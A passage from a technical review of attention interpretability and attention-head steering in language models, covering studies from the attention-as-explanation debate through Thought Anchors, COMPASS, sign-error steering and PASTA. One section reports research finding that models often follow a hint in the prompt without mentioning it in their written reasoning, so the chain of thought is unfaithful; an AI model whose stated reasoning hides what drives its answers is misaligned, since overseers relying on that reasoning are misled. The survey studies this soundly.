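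Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided the mixing problem by testing only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, whichever words those vectors came from. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In models with two attention layers, one over the words in each sentence and one over the sentences, they tested only the last layer.

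In those models, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random sentence. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often carry the same evidence.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. For 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, ranking items by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking them by attention in more than half of the texts. The gradient is the rate at which the decision changes with each attention weight, so it depends on the item's vector, which the weight does not include. The worked example of weight times value shows the same gap. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, a milder claim than Jain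 and Wallace's title.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but disputed their search for alternative weights. The search picked new weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the model that computes them, so it may have found weights that no trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

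They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by retraining them with equal weights on every word. On one set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset is a poor test of attention. On the diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between these runs, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for such patients less surprising.

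In their most informative test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. They compared its performance with these weights to its performance with weights from an adversary, a second LSTM they trained to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
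|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal ones on all four datasets and gave the best results on three. The adversary's weights did worse than equal ones on both sets of reviews, though not on the hospital records. This test therefore shows that the original weights are informative, but not whether they caused the first network's predictions, because a list of important words could help a second network even if the first made little use of it.

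Tutek and Šnajder raised another difficulty, which is that an adversary that must copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to pick up the same patterns and so attend to similar words. They also cited 2019 work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to keep their attention off chosen words without losing accuracy. This matters for steering because it shows that a training loss can move attention while the model keeps using the same information.

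The dispute is unresolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides relied on experiments and that neither has definitive theoretical support. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that later formal arguments against attention weights as explanations are wrong. They isolate the effective part of an attention matrix and report that it has a causal role in tasks that depend on context. Even on their account, a reader has to separate this part from the rest before using the weights as an explanation.

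The 2019 figures don't apply to large language models, which have hundreds of heads in dozens of layers, because changing an early head alters the input to every later layer. The two designs still help in thinking about steering. Editing attention in a frozen model resembles Jain and Wallace's intervention, because the model never learned to produce the new weights. Training a model to attend differently is closer to Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, because the rest of the network can adapt. If one approach failed, that wouldn't show that the other fails.

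### Three measures of a sentence's importance

Reasoning models write long chains of thought, which lets researchers intervene on whole sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared three measures of a sentence's importance in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a text-only model. They chose 10 hard mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time and used one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each problem. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

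The first measure, resampling, needs no access to the model's internals. The researchers cut the chain just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same from just after the sentence. They left out continuations that replaced the sentence with one that meant much the same. A sentence is important if the two sets of continuations produce different distributions of answers, as measured by KL divergence.

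One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three binary digits and each of the others needs four. The model was initially heading for 20 because it counted four digits for every 6. At sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead, and far more of the continuations then reached 19. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, misses the importance of this sentence because the model has not yet done the calculation that the sentence starts.

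The second measure is based on attention. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues computed the average attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads spread this attention fairly evenly, while others concentrated it on a few sentences. The team called the most concentrated ones receiver heads. Heads' concentration scores were fairly stable between two halves of the problems (a correlation of 0.67). Pairs of receiver heads also tended to favour the same sentences (a correlation of 0.60), but so did pairs of randomly chosen heads, to a lesser degree (0.45).

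The third measure, attention suppression, blocks attention to one sentence in every head and layer and records how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. The later text stays the same, so this measures a sentence's direct effect. Resampling also includes indirect effects, because a different sentence can change the reasoning the model writes after it.

Sentences that make a plan or express doubt score high on both resampling and receiver attention, and routine calculations score low on both. Sentences that check earlier work receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have less effect on the final answer.

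The agreement is weak for individual sentences. Receiver attention had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later sentences under resampling. The average correlation between suppression and resampling was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, because the measures capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy. But a correlation of about 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, so someone who used receiver heads to pick out the sentences that matter would often pick the wrong ones. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that a sentence's position in the chain affects its receiver score.

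The researchers also disabled the receiver heads on 32 problems and compared the result with disabling other heads, drawn mostly at random from the same layers. The intact model solved 64.1%. With 256 of its 1,920 heads disabled, it solved 48.8% when they were receiver heads and 52.7% when they were other heads, a small gap given the wide margins of error. With 512 disabled, the figures were 27.7% and 37.3%, a statistically significant difference. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than other heads in the same layers, but the difference was clear only when about a quarter of the model's heads were disabled.

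Disabling a head also removes information unrelated to the sentences it attends to most, and suppressing a sentence blocks every head's attention to it. Neither experiment blocks only a receiver head's attention to a given sentence, which is the connection a steering method would try to strengthen.

### Heads that follow the reasoning

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how models write an answer after they finish reasoning. They tested three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek R1. Making the models skip the reasoning lowered accuracy on 500 mathematics problems by about 10%, so the reasoning helped.

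The researchers ranked heads by how much attention the answer's tokens gave to the reasoning. The top 10 heads in each model were mostly in the middle layers, and the researchers called these reasoning-focus heads. They excluded some high-scoring heads in the early layers, which spread their attention almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions and so would score well on any long text. As the model wrote its answer, the attention of the middle-layer heads moved forward through the reasoning, often stopping near a word such as "wait". Very few of these heads were also retrieval heads, as identified by Wu and colleagues' copying score.

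The attention pattern of one of these heads suggested a possible explanation for an error. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was simplifying an expression and dropped the constant term, −24, after writing "C is 0" in its reasoning. At that point the head attended strongly to an earlier remark that the r³ term was 0 and could be ignored. Attention averaged over all heads fell mostly on nearby words and did not show this link. Zhang, Lin and colleagues infer that the model confused the two terms. This is plausible, but they did not test whether removing or changing the remark would prevent the error.

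They did use activation patching to test whether answers depend on the reasoning in general. They wrote pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does, and lined up the two chains of thought to end with the same phrase apart from the answer. Then they copied the residual stream at the token that states the answer at the end of the reasoning from one run into the other. This moved the model's output up to about halfway from one answer to the other.

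Patching this token worked in the early and middle layers, then stopped working at about the depth where patching the last tokens before the final answer began to work. The middle layers seem to carry the answer from the reasoning to where the model writes it out. The reasoning-focus heads are in roughly the right layers to do this, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues patched the residual stream rather than the heads, so other heads in those layers could be responsible. Because the patched token was the conclusion itself, the result shows that the final answer depends on the conclusion stated in the reasoning, but not how much the earlier steps contributed.

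### Large weights with small effects

Two studies from 2026 compare attention and causal effect input by input, and in both the largest weights are often in the wrong place.

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers to tell whether an elliptic curve, an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, has rank 0 or rank 1. The rank is the number of independent rational solutions of infinite order. Each model receives 128 numbers. The number at each prime position p comes from counting the curve's solutions modulo p, and these determine the numbers at the other positions. The models were right about 99% of the time.

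In the first layer, 198 of the 200 heads across the 50 models attended more to prime positions than to the others. Konda then patched each position in turn in one representative model, copying its value from a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve. An effect of 1 would mean the patch moved the output all the way to the rank-0 curve's output. The table compares the average effect over 200 pairs of curves with the attention from one first-layer head.

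| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect, though the head gave it almost no attention. Position 11 got more attention than any other position in the table but wasn't among the ten with the largest effects. Three of those ten weren't primes. Attention correctly indicated that primes matter in general, but it was a poor guide to which primes matter.

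The comparison covers only one of the four heads in that layer. Since only attention moves information between positions, some head must pass on the value at position 31, and it may be one of the other three. Even the largest patch closes only 3.4% of the gap between the two outputs.

The other case involves routing between layers rather than tokens. In a standard transformer, every layer adds its output to the residual stream at full strength. Block Attention Residuals, a design that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead gives each attention or MLP layer a weighted average of what earlier parts of the network produced for the same token. The weights come from a softmax, as attention weights do. The mass on a source here is the share of a layer's input that comes from that earlier part of the network.

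Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model with this design. Each of the 200 test prompts lists keys with their values and asks for the value of one key, giving four options. Javadov removed one source at a time by setting its weights to zero and rescaling the others, much as Serrano and Smith had done, and measured how much the log probability of the right answer fell.

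| Source | Mass, attention layers | Drop when removed | Mass, MLP layers | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks of layers | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Last completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the MLP layers, the current block had more than twice the mass of the token embedding, but removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current block. The last completed block had almost a tenth of the mass in both kinds of layer, but removing it had little effect. Averaging probably accounts for part of the mismatch, because the table averages the mass over all layers, while nearly all of the embedding's effect came from the first third.

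Javadov also ran an ordinary model through the same software with a fixed rule for the routing. Whatever the prompt, the rule put an average mass of 0.84 on the current block, exactly as its formula predicts. Those weights were just as easy to read but contained nothing the model had learned. The trained model got only 54% of the questions right. Results from a single small model on an artificial task also can't establish how common such mismatches are.

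### Can a reader mark the steps that matter?

Attention supervision needs someone to mark the important steps first. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether that is possible from the text alone. They measured a step's importance by its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from the text s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after step a is added to s. Both estimates come from having the model continue 50 times from each point. A step counts as consequential if it almost certainly changed the probability by more than 0.1.

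In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences about a possible mistake that look equally important to a reader. The first had no effect. The second led the model to find a sign error in the position of a point, and the probability of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

Consequential steps are rare, and made up only 1.8% of steps in mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with its long-form thinking switched off. Du and colleagues asked four language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate every step. They scored the ratings by how well these ranked consequential steps above the others, and compared the scores with a ceiling that allows for measurement noise. The best of the four models reached about a ninth of the ceiling. Models that the researchers trained on the measured values reached about half of the ceiling on solutions with wrong answers, but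 only 10% to 20% of it on solutions with correct answers.

The judges were language models, so human annotators might do better. But the trained models learned from thousands of measured steps and still did badly on correct solutions, which suggests that the text often lacks the necessary information.

A low advantage also doesn't mean that an annotator was wrong to mark a step. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a logical expression, where a strong model will work out each part correctly whenever it starts again. No step changes its chances of answering correctly, even though the answer logically depends on every part. Advantage measures whether writing a step changed the likely outcome, not whether later text uses the step, which matters more for steering attention.

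A chain of thought can also be unfaithful, so a step that a head attends to may not be the real reason for the answer. Du and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. In their own test, Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, with or without a hint that the author was not. The hint raised the share of answers that sided with the author from 37% to 95% and cut the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In most of the hinted responses, then, the written reasoning had little effect on the answer, and a head that attended closely to it would have been attending to a justification. Du and colleagues also cite evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a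 model needs it to get the answer right.

### Measuring steps by removing them

Instead of asking a reader which steps matter, researchers can remove each one and measure what happens. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a method for this called AttriCoT. It splits the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences, and deletes one unit at a time. After each deletion, the model processes the remaining text without writing anything new, and the method records the average log probability per token of every later unit. It then fits a linear equation for each output unit yₜ:

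log P(yₜ) ≈ γₜ + Σₛ αₛₜ I(xₛ) + Σ_τ β_τₜ I(y_τ)

The xₛ are the units of the prompt, the y_τ are the earlier units of the response, and I is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it has been deleted. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, and γₜ is a constant. If deleting a sentence lowers the log probability of the final answer from −0.2 to −1.5, the sentence's score for that answer is about 1.3. Scoring every pair in a prompt and response with 60 units takes about 60 passes through the model, which is far less computation than generating 100 continuations from each sentence.

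Wei and colleagues compared methods by deleting the units each ranked highest, up to 20% of them, and measuring how far the log probability of later text fell. On school mathematics problems with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, AttriCoT scored 217 and the suppression method from *Thought Anchors* scored 182. The best ranking by a prompted language model scored 154, consistent with the finding that such models judge importance poorly. A method that used attention weights scored at most 111. It zeroed the weights on a unit in a single layer and estimated the effect through a shortened version of the network, so its low score may be due as much to this approximation as to the attention weights.

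AttriCoT did better than the suppression method in nearly every combination of four models and five datasets, though the comparison favours it because Wei and colleagues evaluate its scores by deleting units, which is also how it computes them. AttriCoT also scores the prompt, so researchers could use it to check whether an annotated phrase affects the answer before steering any head towards it.

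However, a low score would not prove that a unit is irrelevant to the answer. The standard version deletes one unit at a time, and the linear equation has no term for combinations. If two sentences both state that a number has 19 binary digits, deleting either one may change almost nothing. Both will then score near zero, even if the answer depends on having at least one.

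## Controlled tests of whether a located head is a good place to intervene

A head may seem like a good place to intervene because it attends to a cue or because its output predicts a correct answer. Researchers can test this by comparing the effects of the same intervention on the chosen heads and on matched random heads, which are drawn at random from the same layers. Several studies from 2026 ran such tests on reasoning tasks, and their results seem to conflict. Most of them change a head's output by disabling the head, replacing its output or adding a vector to it. Only one also changes attention weights, so most of the evidence bears on attention steering indirectly.

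### What a fair test requires

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang examined the simplest intervention, disabling one head at a time, in GPT-2 small. In the task, the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth.

A controlled test must first disable the head correctly. Each layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector, with 64 numbers per head, and multiplies it by the output matrix W_O. Disabling a head means setting its 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication. It is easy to zero 64 numbers after the multiplication by mistake, which removes a little of all 12 heads because every head may have contributed to every number. Huang found this mistake in existing code. The effects that code gave for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important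 heads had no head in common.

The performance measure also has to be able to change when a head is disabled. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying problems right and 0% of a set of simple additions. Disabling a head can't lower a score of 0%, and when the score is near 100%, it can make the right answers much less probable without changing any of the model's answers. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

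Finally, the chosen heads need to have a larger effect than matched controls on new data. Huang picked the top five heads using 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Disabling one of the five lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average cut was about 3% for heads drawn at random from the whole model and 5% for heads drawn at random from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five.

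Even this doesn't show that the five heads specialise in copying. Disabling them also lowered the log probability of the right answer on the addition task by about 0.27. The gap between the two tasks wasn't clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). Four of the five are in the first two layers, which feed every later layer, so disabling them may harm almost any task. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the chosen heads did affect copying much more than addition.

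### Steering heads towards correct answers

The most positive result comes from Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, who steered a few heads in three models and improved their mathematics. They first ran each model on training problems with a prompt that asks for the answer directly. For every head, they recorded the output at the last token of the prompt, and averaged it separately over the problems the model went on to get right and those it got wrong. The unit vector θ points from the second average to the first. Steering adds a multiple of it to the head's output a:

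a → a + kσθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, and k sets the steering strength. Like the method Ma and colleagues tried, this steers activations rather than changing attention weights.

Every head has such a direction, whether or not it affects the answer. To choose among them, Dutta and colleagues scored each head by its likely effect on the first token the model writes:

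s = u · (σ W_O θ), where u = W_Uᵀ(p₊ − p₋)

The vectors p₊ and p₋ record how often each token begins the model's right and wrong answers, respectively, and the matrix W_U turns the residual stream into token scores. A head gets a high score if pushing it along θ favours the tokens that tend to begin right answers. The eight highest-scoring heads within a few late layers were then steered.

Steering raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 66.8% to 83.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 76.2% to 89.8% in Qwen3-4B and from 49.4% to 88.0% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. Dutta and colleagues compared the chosen heads with random ones only in Llama and only on MATH-500, a harder set where steering helped much less.

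| Heads steered | Direction | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.8% |
| Eight chosen | Correctness | 45.0% |
| Eight random, same layers | Correctness | 41.1% |
| Eight chosen | Random | 39.7% |

Steering the chosen heads produced about 20 more correct answers out of 500 than steering random heads, which barely improved accuracy. The comparison is well designed because the test problems played no part in choosing the heads, but the margin is modest. The larger gain on GSM8K was checked only indirectly. Steering just the top-ranked head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, and reversing the steering direction in all eight heads lowered it to 46.8%. These checks show that the heads affect the answer, but not whether other heads in the same layers would have worked as well.

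Dutta and colleagues also tried choosing heads by how accurately a probe could predict correctness from the heads' outputs, as in Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method by Li and colleagues. Steering the heads chosen this way lowered accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, in one case from 81.0% to 44.3%. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which heads to steer, at least with steering this strong.

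The prompt discourages the model from showing its work, but steering makes it do so anyway, so the gains need careful interpretation. In one problem, half of Mary's 30 sheep give 1 kg of milk a day each and the other half give 2 kg each. Llama's direct answer was 15 kg. After steering, it began with "To find the total milk collected" and worked out 15 + 30 = 45. Asking Llama to reason step by step gave 83.4% on GSM8K, almost the same as steering, although the steered answers were shorter. Right answers mostly began with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign, so the scoring rule favours heads that can make the model write "To". Forcing the model to start with that word might achieve much of the gain without steering any head. The experiments fit the reading that these heads can switch the model from stating an answer to working one out, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's subtitle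 to find where reasoning lives.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of direction in a model that always writes out its reasoning. They trained a small transformer, with 3 million parameters and 22 heads, on a number puzzle called ChainSearch. In one puzzle, the model must make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. It can do this with 10 × 50 − 75, but if it starts with 6 × 75 = 450, it can no longer reach the target and has to go back. A program can check whether the target is still reachable after each step, so the researchers know exactly which steps are sound.

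By the end of a solution, probes on the model's internal values could distinguish traces that ended in a right answer from those that didn't, with an AUROC of about 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But steering didn't reliably help. Nwadike and colleagues varied how many heads they steered and compared the results on 256 test problems with and without steering. In the best settings, steering fixed five wrong answers and spoiled three or four right ones. Steering all 22 heads along the probes' directions fixed three and spoiled seven. On 512 problems, steering the heads that best separated right from wrong traces was not consistently better than steering random heads.

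The interventions were strong enough to change how long the solutions were and how often the model backtracked. The model also had room to improve. It gets 71% of problems right without steering, so it would have gotten about 74 of the 256 wrong. An improvement as large as the one in the table above would have meant a net gain of about 11 correct answers, but the best result here was a net gain of two. The experiment can rule out a large benefit more confidently than a small one.

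Nwadike and colleagues also trained vectors directly to make a correct final answer more likely. These failed too, which makes it less likely that a poor choice of direction was the only problem. But the training kept the model's original search fixed and changed only the probability of the final expression, so it didn't train the vectors to improve the search.

### A mistake that no single head carries

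Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied a much narrower failure, in which a language model working through a long calculation writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does everything else correctly. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, calculated a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because of one wrong sign. The researchers collected such errors from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on determinants and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured its lead, which is the score of the sign the model wrote minus the score of the other sign. A lead of 1 means the written sign is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

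In 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task, the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network, and the MLP layers there contributed most of it. Disabling attention heads had very little effect. On new data, disabling any single head changed the average lead by no more than about 0.5 and never flipped a sign. In Qwen, the wrong sign led by 5.19 on average in 147 determinant errors. Disabling the head that seemed to contribute most lowered this lead by only 0.17. Disabling all the heads in its layer, at the position where the model writes the sign, corrected none of the errors.

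Acting on several MLP layers together worked better. Agarwal and colleagues removed the part of five late layers' output that favours one sign over the other. This lowered Qwen's average lead by 2.52 and flipped 24 of the 147 signs, compared with about two for random sets of five layers. Doing this to any one layer had little effect, which suggests that several layers write the same sign and the others can compensate when one is changed.

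Testing heads one at a time could miss this kind of sharing among heads. Agarwal and colleagues found some sharing in Gemma, where disabling a group of heads lowered the lead on integration problems by 1.64 in the first batch of data and 0.80 in the second, though the MLP layers had a larger effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) report a clearer case in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They copied head outputs from runs in which the model reasoned step by step into runs in which it answered directly. Copying one head at a time made no meaningful difference, but copying a selected set together moved the model's predictions towards those of the reasoning runs. Random values didn't have this effect, and values from a different problem had a weaker one. These controls show that the content of the outputs matters,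 but not that the selected heads are better than others.

The sign study's broader argument is about whether finding where a model decides something makes it possible to change the decision there. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted the direction that separates "−" from "+" at two late MLP layers in each model. On new data, the largest subtraction flipped between 4% and 93% of wrong minus signs, depending on the model and task. Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 across all the data. Phi-4 had the highest share of errors peaking late (97% on determinants and 100% on integration), yet it was the hardest to change, with about 4% flipped on each task, as the researchers had predicted before scoring the new data. In Phi-4, about 15 layers contribute to the sign, and the median lead on determinants is 17.8, so even a large subtraction rarely overturns it.

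Phi-4 counts as well localised here by a coarse measure, that its errors peak in the last quarter of the network. It would rank much lower on a finer measure, such as how many layers contribute to the decision. The result therefore shows that knowing roughly where a decision appears isn't enough to guide steering, but not that all localisation is uninformative about it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a similar 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that locating a fact in a model by causal tracing doesn't predict where editing the weights will change it.

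Even the successful steering made the model write fewer minus signs, whether or not they were wrong. In Llama-3.3-70B, the steering strength that flipped 35% of the wrong minus signs on determinants also flipped 95% of the correct ones, and it left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged, as one would expect from a direction built by subtracting "+" from "−". Such steering helps only someone who already knows which minus signs are wrong.

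### Why the results differ

The results most plausibly conflict because steering has to do different things in each task. Llama could already solve most of the GSM8K problems by working through them, but the prompt discouraged it from doing so, and a small push on the first word was enough to bring that ability back. The ChainSearch model already writes out its search every time, so there is no better way of working for steering to switch on. Steering would have to improve the choice of individual steps, which is much harder to do by adding the same vector to every problem. The sign errors are similar, since the model is already working through the calculation and the right change depends on the case.

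The studies also choose heads differently, which may matter. Nwadike and colleagues ranked heads by how well they separated right from wrong traces, which resembles the probe rule that did badly in the COMPASS experiments. Nobody has tried the COMPASS score on ChainSearch. But the choice of heads can't easily explain why steering all 22 heads failed, unless helpful and harmful heads cancelled out.

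The COMPASS score counts only a head's direct effect on the output and ignores what later layers do with the head's output. Agarwal and colleagues found that a similar measure can overestimate or underestimate a head's importance. One head in Phi-4 had a larger direct effect than any MLP layer, but disabling it changed almost nothing. The Gemma heads that did matter had almost no direct effect and worked through later MLP layers. Dutta and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing heads near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the result. But their method will tend to miss earlier heads that gather information from the prompt, which are usually the heads one would want to steer.

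The measures differ as well. A change to the first word can alter everything the model writes afterwards, and accuracy on a complete answer reflects those changes. Agarwal and colleagues scored one token in a solution the model had already written, so they would miss any effect a head had on earlier steps. Their experiment also tests whether a head is necessary, whereas steering tests whether intervening on it is enough to change the answer. Model size may also matter, but the only very small model was also the only one trained on ChainSearch, so these studies can't separate the effect of size from that of the task.

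### Heads that carry a misleading hint

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found stronger evidence that a few heads can carry a cue, although the cue was a misleading one. They gave models multiple-choice questions with one of four kinds of hint towards a wrong option: a statement such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example that gave the same question a wrong answer. They looked at questions that a model answered correctly without the hint but for which it chose the hinted option when the hint was present.

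To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced a head's output with its output for the same question without the hint, and checked whether this restored the right answer. They ranked heads in a band of middle and late layers by this test, then patched the top eight together on test cases. This restored the right answer in 92% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8%. Some of the Llama test cases had also been used to choose the heads, so the 92% may be slightly high.

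The same heads matter for several kinds of hint. When the researchers left out one kind while choosing the heads, patching the top eight still restored 60% to 98% of the answers that kind had changed in the two models tested. The effect is less concentrated in Qwen-2.5-14B, where eight heads restored 44% and sixteen restored 58%. The heads also matter much less when the model writes a free-form answer instead of picking a letter. Patching them restored 15.6% of such answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama, where the best random set of heads restored 5.4%.

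Where heads attended was a poor guide to which ones mattered. Gupta and colleagues called a head a reader if its strongest attention most often fell on the letter of the hinted option. They called it a writer if patching it restored many answers but it mostly attended elsewhere. Ranking heads by their attention to the hint would have selected the readers. In one experiment with the Llama base model, however, patching three readers restored only 2% to 3% of answers, while patching three writers restored 48% to 54%. Patching random sets of six heads restored 1% to 2% on average.

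Attention to the hinted letter isn't reliable evidence that a head is reading the hint, because the letter also appears in the list of options. With no hint in the prompt, the reader heads attended most strongly to a given wrong letter in 22% to 47% of cases where the model was about to choose it, compared with 4% of cases where it answered correctly. Some of their attention therefore reflects the answer the model is forming.

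Gupta and colleagues also changed attention weights directly. In every head and layer, they added log λ to the attention scores from later tokens to the hint. This multiplies the hint's attention weights by λ before the softmax normalizes them. In Gemma-2-2b, setting λ to 0.1 removed 75% of the wrong answers that the hint had added. When the same hint sentence pointed to the right option, it removed 76% of the accuracy gained from the hint. In a smaller test on Llama, the figures were 85% and 60%.

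Attention to a cue can thus help or harm, depending on whether the cue is right, and the size of the attention weight doesn't show which. Even when a hint began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", Gemma-2-2b picked the hinted option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without the hint. A method that raises attention to marked words depends on the annotator marking the right ones, because the heads that use them may use wrongly marked words just as readily.

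Gupta and colleagues ran the closest test of steering only the heads that attend to a cue (the readers). They used versions of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning; the later versions follow hints more strongly. They scaled one version's attention to the hint to try to match how often the other version's readers attended to the hinted letter. Scaling attention in six middle layers just below the readers moved the hint's effect on the answer 75% to 99% of the way to the other version's level. Scaling it only in the readers changed where they attended, but moved the hint's effect less than halfway in OLMo and no closer in Tulu. These estimates are rough because they come from only 57 and 54 questions, but they suggest that much of the hint's influence had already spread to other positions, or passed through other heads, before the readers attended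 to it.

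## Experiments that redirect attention without training

Attention reweighting is the most direct test of what happens when a head attends more to a cue. It edits attention scores while the model runs and leaves its parameters unchanged, so any change in the answer must come from the edit.

### PASTA and the score bias

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, ICLR 2024; preprint 2023) introduced PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach), the method that most later work builds on. A user marks part of the prompt, such as an instruction to answer in JSON. In each selected head, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on all unmarked tokens by a small factor r, normally 0.01, then divides all the weights by their new total so that they sum to 1 again.

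This is the same as adding log r to the unmarked tokens' scores before the softmax, because r × exp(s) = exp(s + log r). For r = 0.01, that lowers the unmarked scores by about 4.6. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so raising the marked scores by 4.6 instead would have the same effect.

Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the first token, 0.05 to the cue and 0.15 to everything else. The table shows what two different biases do.

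| Bias on the cue's score | Cue's weight before rescaling | First token | Cue | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.69 (doubles the weight) | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 4.61 (PASTA) | 5.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.03 |

PASTA chooses heads by the effect of steering them, so it doesn't have to assume that a head that tracks a cue is also a good one to steer. Zhang, Singh and colleagues steered each head on its own, using 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, and kept the heads that ranked near the top on all four. For LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, this takes about 4 million runs of the model and leaves between 25 and 86 heads.

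The four tasks were answering in JSON, replacing "she" and "he" with "they", naming a person's occupation from a biography, and accepting a new fact that contradicts an old one. These are LLaMA-7B's average scores.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 67.3 |
| Asterisks around the marked text | 49.4 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 73.5 |
| PASTA, heads chosen without the tested task | 85.9 |
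| PASTA, heads chosen with the tested task | 95.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 22 points is the difference between the last row and the worked examples. The gain falls to 12 points when the heads are chosen without using the tested task.

Steering also made some results worse. GPT-J, the other model, wrote valid JSON 91.5% of the time with PASTA, up from 28.8%, but the share of its answers containing the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Steering all of LLaMA-7B's heads on the JSON task did worse than no steering. Zhang, Singh and colleagues compared their chosen heads with all heads, whole layers and single heads, so their results don't show how well a random set of 50 heads would have done.

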